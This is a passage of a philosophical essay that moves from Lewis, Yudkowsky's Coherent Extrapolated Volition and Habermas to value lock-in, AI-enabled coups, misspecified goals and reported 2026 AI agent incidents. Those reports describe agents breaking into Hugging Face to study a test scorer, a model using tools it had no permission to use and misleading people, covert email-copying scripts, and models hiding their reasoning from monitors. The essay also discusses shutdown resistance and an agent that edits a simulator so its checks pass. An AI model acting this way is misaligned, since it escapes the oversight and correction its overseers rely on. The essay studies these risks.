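A more sensible version of the argument is that people who can't see the value of something are likely to destroy it. A tree may stay beautiful however the logger sees it, but not after he has cut it into beams. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously but denies that it follows from a scientific view of the world, because people who hold that view can be vegetarians, art critics or Zen masters. A surgeon may think of a patient as a mechanism for three hours, and what matters is whether she still sits down with him afterwards and asks how he feels.

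### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to find a way for a few programmers to build a superintelligence without imposing their values on everyone. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred's decision is for box A, his "volition", or what he would want if he knew the facts, is for box B.

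Yudkowsky wanted the machine to extend this reasoning to all of humanity. It would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. If Fred wanted to kill Steve out of hatred but also wanted to become someone who didn't hate, the machine would not count killing Steve as part of his volition. It would also model how people would develop together, since nobody forms their values alone.

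The machine would then look for where people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to weigh how strong and clear a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. He wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop visibly and safely.

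Yudkowsky meant all this only as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace. On a mailing list, he added that those wishes might even be for something other than a friendly AI. Before finishing the essay, he demoted his rules for weighing agreement because they might make a bad first design too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky tried hard not to be a Conditioner. He wrote that the programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and he tested his plan by imagining that terrorists were building the machine. He would not want them to write their own morality into it. The best advice he could give them was to ask what everyone, themselves included, would want if they were wiser, and he thought he should follow the same advice.

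But Yudkowsky admitted, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would choose whose wishes to count at the start (living humans, but not chimpanzees), how far to extrapolate them, and whether anyone should inspect the result. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would let people of one era veto a later one, and he pointed out that Americans in 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, including interracial marriage.

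Carlsmith finds the programmers "noticeably reminiscent" of the Conditioners. The plan would spread influence from a few people to everyone alive, a large improvement, but the present generation would still shape all later ones. Its members would at least be consulted as the people they might become, and the result could leave humanity's unsettled questions open.

A more immediate problem is that nobody could easily check the machine's account of what people would want. Yudkowsky warned against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he thought different precautions applied to machines, and his plan could sometimes override people's stated wishes if their future selves would be horrified by them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves can ignore or bully their actual selves. A superintelligence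 might know Fred's better self far more accurately than any politician could, but Fred would still have to trust that it did.

### Domination without Conditioners

The German social theorists Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno had a similar worry, but did not rely on God or a Tao. They completed the first version of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in 1944, while in exile in California. Like Lewis, they saw Bacon as a spokesman for the wish to master nature. They argued that people had hoped to free themselves from fear by making everything calculable and usable, and had then come to treat each other and themselves the same way.

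Their best-known example is Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The ship escapes, but the rowers hear nothing and must keep rowing, while Odysseus hears the song and can't act on it. To master nature, he has had to command other people and suppress his own desires. Even the man in charge has to submit to this system, so there are no Conditioners above it.

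The story describes a real pattern. A factory owner who times his machines may start timing his workers' toilet breaks, perhaps because his competitors do. But Horkheimer and Adorno tend to present the pattern as the inevitable result of reason itself, and history doesn't support that. As people gained enormous control over nature during the past two centuries, many countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote. Industrial societies also built the death camps. Technology seems to have made both better and worse treatment of people possible.

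Habermas, who had worked as Adorno's assistant, later objected that his teachers had overlooked another use of reason. People reason to control things, but also to reach an understanding with each other. When two neighbours argue about a fence and one persuades the other, neither has treated the other as something to control. On this view, the danger is that control replaces discussion in matters people ought to settle by talking.

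### People whom other people designed

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas applied this thought to parents who might choose their children's genes. A daughter can argue with her upbringing. If her father pushes her to play the violin, she can complain, refuse or decide years later that he was right. She can't argue in the same way with a decision he made about her genes before she was born. Habermas feared she might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thought she and her father would lose their equal standing, since he had designed her and she could never do the same to him.

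Habermas objected to only some genetic interventions. He argued that parents may prevent a severe disease because they can reasonably presume that the child would agree, but that they can't presume she would want to be a musician.

People don't choose their own genes, and they can no more reason with chance than with a father. Early upbringing can be irreversible too. A child who hears only Finnish for her first five years can't undo that, but nobody thinks it makes her less than her parents' equal. Carlsmith's Bob would add that the origin of his values makes no difference to his freedom. Habermas could accept that Bob is free and still say that something is wrong with the relationship between Bob and whoever designed him.

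Lewis's argument is more convincing for some traits than for others. A girl whose parents gave her perfect pitch can ignore it and become a plumber. Making her so devoted to them that she never wanted to leave home would be much closer to what Lewis feared, because it would weaken her ability to object to what they did.

### What choice and wide access would protect

Transhumanists generally reply that nobody should design everyone else. More's amendments leave the decisions to individuals, and Bostrom argued in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that everybody should ideally have the chance to become posthuman, because limiting it to a small elite would be unfair. If billions of people made different choices for themselves, there would be no single plan for humanity and nobody in the position of the Conditioners.

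Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) also answers the philosopher Hans Jonas, who feared that genetic engineering would put the living in bondage to the dead. Bostrom thought it odd to suppose that more capable descendants would be helpless against their ancestors' choices, since they would have the means to make themselves less healthy or less intelligent if they wanted to. This is also a strong reply to Habermas, because the inequality he describes depends partly on the design being permanent, and at technological maturity the daughter could remove whatever her father had put in.

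However, she would use the technology to change herself only if she wanted to. Bostrom's reply works for health, memory or intelligence, which leave a person able to reject her parents' plans. It fails if they design her to want to stay as she is, because that desire would stop her from ever using the technology to change it.

Leaving choices to parents can also harm people, even without a central plan. In parts of India and China, many couples used ultrasound scans and abortion to have sons. Millions of these private decisions produced a shortage of women that no government wanted.

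A technology can be widely used while only a few people control it. Billions of people own smartphones, but a few companies decide what software the phones run. If everyone relied on implants or AI advisers that needed updates from one supplier, that supplier's owners would have much of the power Lewis described to withhold the technology from others. Individual choice protects people best when they can change suppliers, have the device removed, and vote out the officials who regulate it.

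### Value lock-in

The dominant age Lewis imagined would have needed to keep control of every later generation, and he didn't explain in detail how it could. He was pleased that earlier planners had failed, including John Locke, who wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. He gave much of the credit for those failures to the obstinacy of "real children".

AI might enable value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how it could happen. Dictators grow old and their successors have ideas of their own, but a computer can store a detailed set of goals, make many copies and correct any copying errors. If AI systems that faithfully pursued those goals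 also ran the police and the army, the regime could in principle last for millions of years.

Lock-in could happen without the mastery of psychology that Lewis imagined. A regime could last even if children grew up as obstinate as ever and hated it, as long as they had no means of changing it. But lock-in would require AI systems that reliably kept their goals, and no outside rival strong enough to interfere. Nobody knows whether either condition would hold for a century, let alone millions of years.

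Locking in values could make moral mistakes permanent, even though few people would mind a permanent end to slavery. People in every past century held some beliefs that now look terrible, and people today probably hold some that will look terrible later. Carlsmith argues that civilisation should become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice, and should make such choices through a fair and inclusive process. He adds that refusing to influence the future at all would leave its values to chance or to other people.

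Alexander admitted that central control, which his Gardener would need, risks producing a Stalin. Carlsmith argues that enhancement could also weaken one reason for letting someone else govern. A voter may now support Lincoln because he is wiser than she is. If both could become as wise as they liked, only their values would differ, and she might well trust her own. Many rulers have also trusted their own values, which is partly why democracies have checks and balances.

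### How a small group could seize power with AI

People who seize power usually need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

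They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace human staff, including in the armed forces, with AI systems that obey him personally. A company executive could have AI systems trained to be secretly loyal to him while appearing to serve everybody, and those systems could pass this loyalty on to the systems they helped to build. Or a few people inside a leading AI project could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's, and use them to plan strategy, break into computers and develop weapons.

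To prevent AI systems from being loyal to particular people, Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for a coup, and to build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with one. Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties, and strong computer security would make them harder to insert. To prevent exclusive access, developers could share powerful systems with several institutions, including those that oversee the government, and tell the public what the systems can do. The researchers also advise against concentrating AI development in a single project unless that is needed to reduce other risks.

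This argument concerns incentives and capabilities, so it doesn't establish how likely such a coup is. It is more persuasive than Lewis's account of the Conditioners in one respect, because it requires neither a perfected psychology nor a collapse of morality, and one ambitious person with enough loyal machines might be able to stage the coup.

The safeguards also have limits. An AI system that follows the law will do little to stop a president who has already got the legislature to change the law. Sharing powerful systems more widely makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but gives more people the chance to misuse them. Requiring AI systems to refuse certain orders gives them some independence from the people in charge, which is reassuring only if the systems have good judgement.

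People who use AI to stage a coup might not end up in control. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and would have few people to keep those systems in check. AI systems with goals of their own could then take the power for themselves.

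## What happens if the machine in control has the wrong goals

Anyone who used AI systems to seize power would have to keep relying on them afterwards, and so would a government with better intentions. Near-total control over nature involves far more decisions than people could make. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would do the thinking of at least ten million people. If one person could check a hundred hours of that thinking in an hour, keeping up would still take at least 100,000 checkers on duty at all times. People would have to delegate most of the control and trust the machines to have the right goals.

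Giving control to a machine with the wrong goals is a version of what economists and lawyers call the principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that a principal gives an agent authority to act on her behalf, but the agent may not act in her interests. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that an AI agent with an incomplete goal is most likely to go wrong in situations its designers never considered. A machine remaking nature would repeatedly face such situations because its own changes would create them.

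Experts disagree about whether people could stay in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two camps that expect similarly fast progress. One camp thinks the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, which assumes its operators can control it. The other thinks humanity will lose control and probably die out or lose power for good. Many other experts doubt AI will be transformative enough for either to happen.

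### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised the problem decades before anyone had built a capable AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and must therefore remain under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, was clearly better than its programmer.

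Wiener's main worry was speed, because people can correct a machine only if they see what it is doing and act in time. He compared people who can't do this to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may find out too late that she should have used it.

Wiener described a factory owner who programs his machines to make as many bottles as possible. The owner may go bankrupt because of a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener concluded that if we can't interrupt a machine, we had better be sure its purpose is the one "which we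 really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The warning applies to machines that act too fast for people to correct them, or that do things nobody can undo. If the bottle maker checked his factory every Friday, the same bad instruction would waste only a week's glass.

Wiener also saw a difficulty in wanting a helper that is both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, giving the example of clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. Those slaves, being human, had interests of their own, but Wiener didn't explain why a machine would have aims that conflict with its owner's.

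### Why a clever machine might want the wrong thing

Bostrom and Yudkowsky tried to fill this gap with three claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess engine, which doesn't start helping the meek once it gets good enough at chess. He also suggests how a mind with an arbitrary goal could work. One part would sort situations into kinds, and another would act to bring about one of those kinds. An engineer could in principle choose any kind for the second part to bring about.

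This is a good argument that such minds are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. Engineers don't pick goals at random, and today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of human aims.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means. Bostrom named it in 2012, and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure cancer would both get further with more computers and money, and neither would succeed if somebody switched it off. Carlsmith explains that this is why Yudkowsky expects AI systems to seek power and to stop people from shutting them down.

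Instrumental convergence, the argument that machines with very different goals would seek power and resources as means to them, is fairly strong for a machine that plans far ahead and pursues ever more of something. It is much weaker for a machine that only has to sort today's post, because extra computing power would be of little use to it. A machine also has no reason to fight for power if it expects to lose, and it may do better by cooperating. That reason to cooperate would weaken as people gave it more control.

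The fragility of value is the claim that a goal very close to ours could still lead to a terrible world if a powerful enough machine pursued it. Yudkowsky's example, from a 2009 essay, is a machine that has every human value except our dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Carlsmith calls the claim one of the core intuitions behind traditional worries about AI, and says there is a lot to discuss about whether it is right.

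### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this claim for a simple mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. She gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the machine can increase one feature only by reducing another.

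They first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature left out of its goal will be at the lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted feature further to get a bit more of something its goal includes.

This isn't always bad for the person, but they also worked out two conditions under which the machine eventually makes her worse off than when it started, whichever features she mentioned and whatever method it uses. First, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm.

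A small example shows how this depends on power. Suppose a village has ten hectares of land, half farmland and half forest, and the true value of the land to the villagers is

√farmland + √forest.

An even split is best, with a value of 4.47. The villagers give the land to a machine whose goal counts only farmland.

| Hectares the machine can convert | Farmland | Forest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
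| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The machine has the same mistaken goal in every row. If it can convert one hectare, the villagers lose about 0.02, which they might never notice. If it can convert all five, they lose 1.31, almost sixty times as much. They lose more from the last hectare than from the first four together, so the step from a lot of control to total control does the most harm.

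A transhumanist might object that a powerful machine wouldn't be limited to ten hectares. If it reclaimed another ten from the sea and farmed all twenty, the value would be √20, which is 4.47 again, and with still more land the villagers would be better off. Growth can therefore make up for a bad goal if farmland can replace forest, but not if the villagers need some of both, for instance because the forest keeps their water clean. If the true value were √farmland × √forest, a world without forest would be worth nothing however much food it produced. This would be a small case of what Bostrom calls flawed realisation.

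A bad goal can also look good at first. Suppose the village starts with two hectares of farmland and eight of forest, worth 4.24. The machine's first three conversions raise the value to 4.47, and only the fourth lowers it. Villagers who tested the machine on three hectares would conclude that it shared their values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pattern in a service that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but the goal includes only the first two. Overall value rises for a while and then falls, and the same happens in their example whichever two features the goal includes.

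### Why competence is the danger

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study machines with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. Such goals are attractive because people can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But these goals also leave the machine free to choose methods nobody thought of.

In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a utility company asks an AI agent to run the software for an electricity grid. The agent's goal is to have few outages and to pass regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading passes a threshold, so the agent raises the thresholds. Then it changes the simulator so that the software keeps passing. There are now fewer outages but a much greater risk of a disastrous blackout. An incompetent agent would have been safe,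 because it couldn't have got its changes accepted. The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

They also estimate how much a designer would have to tell the machine to make its goal safe. In their model, the number of bits of information is at least

D / p,

where p is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p makes the number enormous. The designer can't describe just one safe future, because that exact future will probably turn out to be unattainable, so she needs a long list of alternatives. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

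This result depends heavily on what the machine can infer. The basic theorem assumes that the machine can't use what it learns about the value of one outcome to judge any other. But people's preferences about similar outcomes are related, and someone who hates a blackout on Monday will also hate one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number would stay very large, but they still assume that the machine can't use what it learns about one group to judge another. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

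They also prove that, under mild conditions, a machine with a flawed goal can be better than no machine if people limit its capabilities by the right amount. In the example of the village with two hectares of farmland, a machine that can convert three hectares gives the villagers the best possible result, and one that can convert all the forest gives them the worst. People who aren't sure they have specified the right goal therefore have a reason to stop well short of near-total control.

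### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, without being told to. OpenAI later said the actions were unintended and came from the agents' attempts to do well on a cybersecurity test. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, about six days after the break-in ended. Wiener had warned that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished.

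Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents had broken in to steal the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. If the agents only wanted the answers, the company could solve the problem by hiding the answers better, but that would not stop agents from studying whatever is grading them.

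In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that this strength partly caused the trouble. The model was supposed to keep going when it met an obstacle, but it sometimes went too far, for example by trying to use tools it had no permission to use. It was also more likely to mislead people about what it had done.

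Agents running on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In one of them, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient", a word Wiener also used.

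On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to someone not authorized to see it, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects the behavior came from safety training meant to help models resist hidden malicious instructions.

### What these incidents do and don't tell us

These cases are good evidence that capable AI systems can pursue unintended goals and reach them in unexpected ways. The July agents' behavior also fits instrumental convergence in a small way, since knowing how a scorer works helps almost anyone who wants a high score.

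They are much weaker evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake, or have any lasting desires at all. Investigators use "motive" to mean the aim that best explains what the agents did. METR says researchers still need to find out what drives such behaviour and how training produces it. The July agents were also taking a hacking test, which made them more likely to hack something than agents doing an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

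The incidents don't show that models steadily get worse as they become more capable. According to Origo, GPT-6 Astra respected more of its limits than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra then got worse again on some measures.

It is even harder to draw conclusions about superintelligence. A far more capable system might understand better what people want, or might be better at hiding that it wanted something else. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the July attack a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last one we get. Rai recounts in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Hassabis also spoke of early warning shots, while Amodei predicted that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. People noticed and stopped the agents this time, which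 is reassuring about systems of roughly this strength but is little evidence about much stronger ones.

### Could machines learn our goals well enough?

An optimist could reply that Wiener's examples of genies and bottle factories are out of date, because engineers no longer write down a complete list of what people care about. A modern chatbot has been trained on text about bankruptcies, and if someone asked it to run a bottle factory, it would probably ask how many bottles the owner could sell.

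The goal might not have to be perfect, either. Suppose the machine in the village gives forest half the weight it deserves. It would then use eight of the ten hectares for farmland and two for forest. The true value would be 4.24, only about 5 percent below the best. Even if it gave forest a tenth of the proper weight, the value would be 3.46, still better than with no forest. When people want some of everything, undervaluing a good thing does much less damage than leaving it out. This counts against the strongest version of the fragility claim, that any small error would ruin everything.

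But the machine would have to give some weight to everything important, including things people haven't thought of yet. Nobody in 1900 would have told a machine to protect the ozone layer. A good model of human wishes might let a machine work out such things for itself, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped for from Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

A system can also learn what people want and still not act on it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had presumably learned from plenty of text in which people object to break-ins. Training that rewards a system for results can teach it to ignore what it has learned about people's wishes, so better knowledge of human values would help only if developers could make the system act on it.

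### Could people still correct the machine?

If people can change a machine's goal as they go, they don't need to get it right at the start. Suppose the villagers check their land after each hectare. As soon as they see six hectares of farmland and four of forest, they tell the machine to count forest instead, and they never lose more than 0.02. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their general model, a person can keep gaining if she regularly updates the goal to cover whatever she currently cares about most, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for her to react. They also show that a machine that left every omitted feature alone would be safe, and that with regular updates it would eventually reach the best possible state. But nobody knows how to make a machine avoid affecting a long and unknown list of things.

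The machine also has to let people change its goal. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason not to, since a machine built to maximize farmland will end up with less of it if the villagers change its goal to include forest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to accept being switched off, because the person reaching for the switch probably has information it lacks. That reason disappears if the machine becomes confident, perhaps wrongly, that it knows best. Russell doesn't regard the problem as solved, and he recently asked AI developers how people could keep power for ever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

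Correcting the machine also requires good information. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. A company with such a model would be like Wiener's patient with ataxia, able to act but badly informed.

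So far, the companies can still correct their systems, as OpenAI did when it refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It could do this because the model was still in testing and nobody outside the company depended on it. A machine that already ran the electricity grid and the hospitals would be much harder to withdraw, even if it didn't resist, because switching it off could kill people. A few of its actions, such as releasing a self-copying organism, might be impossible to reverse.

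### Spreading control over many systems

People could also avoid giving any one machine that much control. If one machine looked after farmland and an equally strong one looked after forest, neither could convert all the land, and the village's land would stay split almost evenly, even though both machines had bad goals. Separate systems could watch each other and report problems.

This works only if the systems have different faults. Ten machines that all ignore the forest would clear it faster than one. Companies often run many copies of one model, which share whatever mistakes its training produced and may cooperate with each other more readily than with people. Rai reports that Amodei described the July agents as behaving like a highly coordinated collective. Systems from different companies would be a better safeguard, but the British evaluation found unauthorised actions by agents from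 two companies, so even rival developers may be producing systems with similar faults.

Carlsmith's worry that competition favours those willing to sacrifice something good for power also applies to rivalry between systems. People could also gradually lose influence in such a world, even if no machine took over.

Dividing control among several machines also means having less control over nature. A village with two rival machines couldn't rearrange its land overnight, even if everyone wanted to. The villagers would get their cures and harvests more slowly, but one mistaken goal would be much less likely to destroy the whole forest.

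## How daily life could be reshaped around machine goals without a takeover

Rival machines that check each other would offer some protection against one bad goal, but little against changes that come from every machine doing its job. Suppose a council pays an agency to visit old people at home, and the agency plans the visits with software whose goal is to complete as many as possible on time. More people get help, and the carers arrive on time. But a widow who used to spend ten minutes telling her carer about the garden now has a carer who washes her, hands her the pills and watches the clock. A machine goal now governs part of her lifeworld, the everyday world of habits and relationships she takes for granted, even though nobody disobeyed an order or seized power.

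Critics of technology describe several changes that could spread this pattern. First, somebody has to make things measurable and available before a machine can optimise them. Automatic systems then take over decisions that people used to reach by talking. Eventually institutions may no longer need people's work, and would then have less reason to serve people.

### Rivers and people as resources

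The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave the best-known account of how things become available for use. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he agreed that technology is a means to human ends but thought this missed the main point. He argued that a technology also affects how things appear to the people who use it. To a mining company, for example, a hillside is a deposit of coal.

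Heidegger thought that older techniques mostly went along with natural processes. A windmill's sails turn when the wind blows, and a peasant sows grain and watches over it as it grows. With modern technology, he thought, people demand that nature supply energy they can extract, store and send wherever they want. A heap of coal lies ready to make heat, which makes steam, which keeps a factory running. Heidegger called anything kept ready for further use like this "standing-reserve". He called the tendency to treat the world this way "enframing" (*Gestell* in German).

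Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years without changing what the river was. He thought the plant did change it, because the river became a supplier of water pressure and the plant's requirements determined what mattered about it. He expected the objection that the Rhine is still there in the landscape, and answered that it is there as something for tour groups sent by the holiday industry to inspect.

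People become part of the reserve too. Heidegger pointed to the phrase "human resources" and to talk of a clinic's supply of patients. He described a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works, whether he knows it or not, for an industry that needs cellulose. The cellulose becomes paper for newspapers and magazines, which supply public opinion on demand. A planner who wants the whole chain to run smoothly has to make the people in it as dependable as the trees. The care agency's software likewise has to track how many carers, as well as how many vans, are free at eight o'clock.

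Heidegger qualified this claim. He held that people never become mere standing-reserve, because they take part in the ordering, and that enframing is not "a fate that compels". He opposed cursing technology as the work of the devil, but he feared that one way of seeing things would drive out all the others. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of someone who sees a forest only as a source of wood and can no longer see it as sacred.

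AI can turn many more things into data, including a tone of voice or a pattern of friendship. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, finds the same urge to measure among transhumanists, who he says tend to treat life as an engineering problem. They hope to greatly increase lifespan, intelligence and well-being, and he finds it telling that they say least about well-being, the hardest of the three to measure. Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, is an exception. The others may say less about well-being simply because it is hard to measure. Doctors also find it easier to agree on whether a patient is alive than on whether she is happy, and few people would call that enframing.

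### Is all modern technology like the Rhine dam?

Heidegger's distinction between old and new technology is hard to maintain. Medieval millers dammed streams to store the water's energy in ponds until they needed it. In a 1949 lecture that he later reworked into the essay, Heidegger wrote that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He dropped the comparison from the published essay, but it shows how much his idea of an "essence" can leave out. The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg complained that the theory gives no way to distinguish electricity from atom bombs.

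Feenberg preferred to look at what people do with particular machines. In the 1980s the French telephone authority gave households a small terminal called the Minitel to look up information, and users turned it into a way to chat and flirt with strangers. The Rhine has changed too. After a fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the river in 1986, the countries along it agreed to bring back the salmon, and engineers later built passes to let fish get around some of the dams.

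A follower of Heidegger could reply that officials now manage the salmon with targets and counts, so the fish are part of the reserve too. But if restoring a river and damming it are both enframing, it's hard to think of anything that would count against the theory.

A narrower claim still holds despite these objections. Somebody has to choose a measure of something before a machine can optimise it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about incomplete goals is a reason to worry about whatever the measure leaves out. In the widow's case, the agency has codes for washing and medicine but none for the garden.

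### From talking to steering

Habermas, who also objected to parents designing their children, described more precisely what happens when systems replace conversation. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he distinguished two ways people coordinate their actions. In what he called the lifeworld, they coordinate by talking. One person makes a claim, the others can ask for reasons, and they act together if they are convinced. Habermas thought that anyone who speaks seriously claims that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she means it. Listeners can challenge any of these claims.

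In what Habermas called the system, people's actions fit together without any such agreement. Somebody who buys a loaf doesn't have to persuade the baker of anything, because money offers the baker a reward. Administrative power coordinates people by threatening a penalty. Habermas called money and power "steering media" because they coordinate behaviour in place of language. He didn't want to abolish them. A city of millions couldn't organise its food supply through discussion, and Hayek's tin manufacturers can adjust to a shortage without consulting one another.

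Habermas thought that money and power can organise production and administration but can't hand on a culture, keep people loyal to one another, or raise children, because these depend on people being convinced. A father can pay his son to visit his grandmother, for example, but not to love her. When money and power take over such tasks anyway, Habermas called this the "colonisation" of the lifeworld. He expected the results to include loss of meaning, weaker solidarity and psychological illness.

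One of Habermas's examples was the welfare state. Welfare law gives people real security, but an office can help someone only after fitting his life into a category that comes with a payment. A man who has been lonely since he retired may receive an allowance. Habermas saw that the same law both protected people's freedom and took some of it away.

The widow's visits changed in much the same way. She and her carer used to decide together whether to start with the pills or a cup of tea. Now the carer may agree that a later visit would be better but be unable to change the route.

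### Is AI another medium like money?

In some ways AI looks like a third steering medium. A ranking system can determine what millions of people read without anyone persuading them. But money works as a medium partly because people can count it, save it and pass it on, and because the law backs it. AI has no equivalent token, although a driver's rating or a credit score comes close.

A bigger difference is that a chatbot, unlike money, can hold a conversation. It can ask the widow about her garden, remember the answer and explain why the carer is late. Its owner can therefore steer people through conversation in parts of life where a price or a regulation would be out of place. Habermas already had a term, "covertly strategic action", for when a speaker appears to seek agreement while pursuing another aim, such as a salesman who pretends to be a friend. With a chatbot, there may be no person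 who intends to deceive. The company wants customers to keep their subscriptions, the designers want the conversations to be pleasant, and training makes the system good at both.

AI therefore seems to be a way for money and power to enter places where they used to work badly, rather than a third medium alongside them. This extends Habermas's theory, which dates from 1981, and it doesn't apply to every use of AI. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem, checks the explanation and argues with it is doing something close to what Habermas meant by reasoning together, even if the company behind the chatbot also profits.

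Transhumanists tend to be more confident that people can find meaning in a life full of new technology. Some evidence supports them. In the 1990s many Deaf people opposed cochlear implants for children, which they saw as an attack on their language and community. The argument went on for years, and some families now use both an implant and sign language. But the device became part of the lifeworld through the kind of open argument that Habermas wanted to protect, and families could refuse the operation.

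Thomas doubts that people will have so much choice under advanced capitalism. He tests transhumanism by its own values, which Max More and Natasha Vita-More say include inclusivity, plurality and the continuous questioning of knowledge. He argues that "data totalitarianism" would undermine the questioning of knowledge, "transcendent conformity" would undermine plurality, and "systemic dehumanization" would undermine inclusivity. Conformity could come about if everybody could choose their own mood and employers promoted the people who were always calm and diligent, because millions of people might then freely choose the same personality.

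But capitalism can't be the whole explanation, because Soviet planners also reduced work to quotas. This kind of pressure seems to come from any strong competition or target that people can't safely ignore.

### When institutions no longer need people

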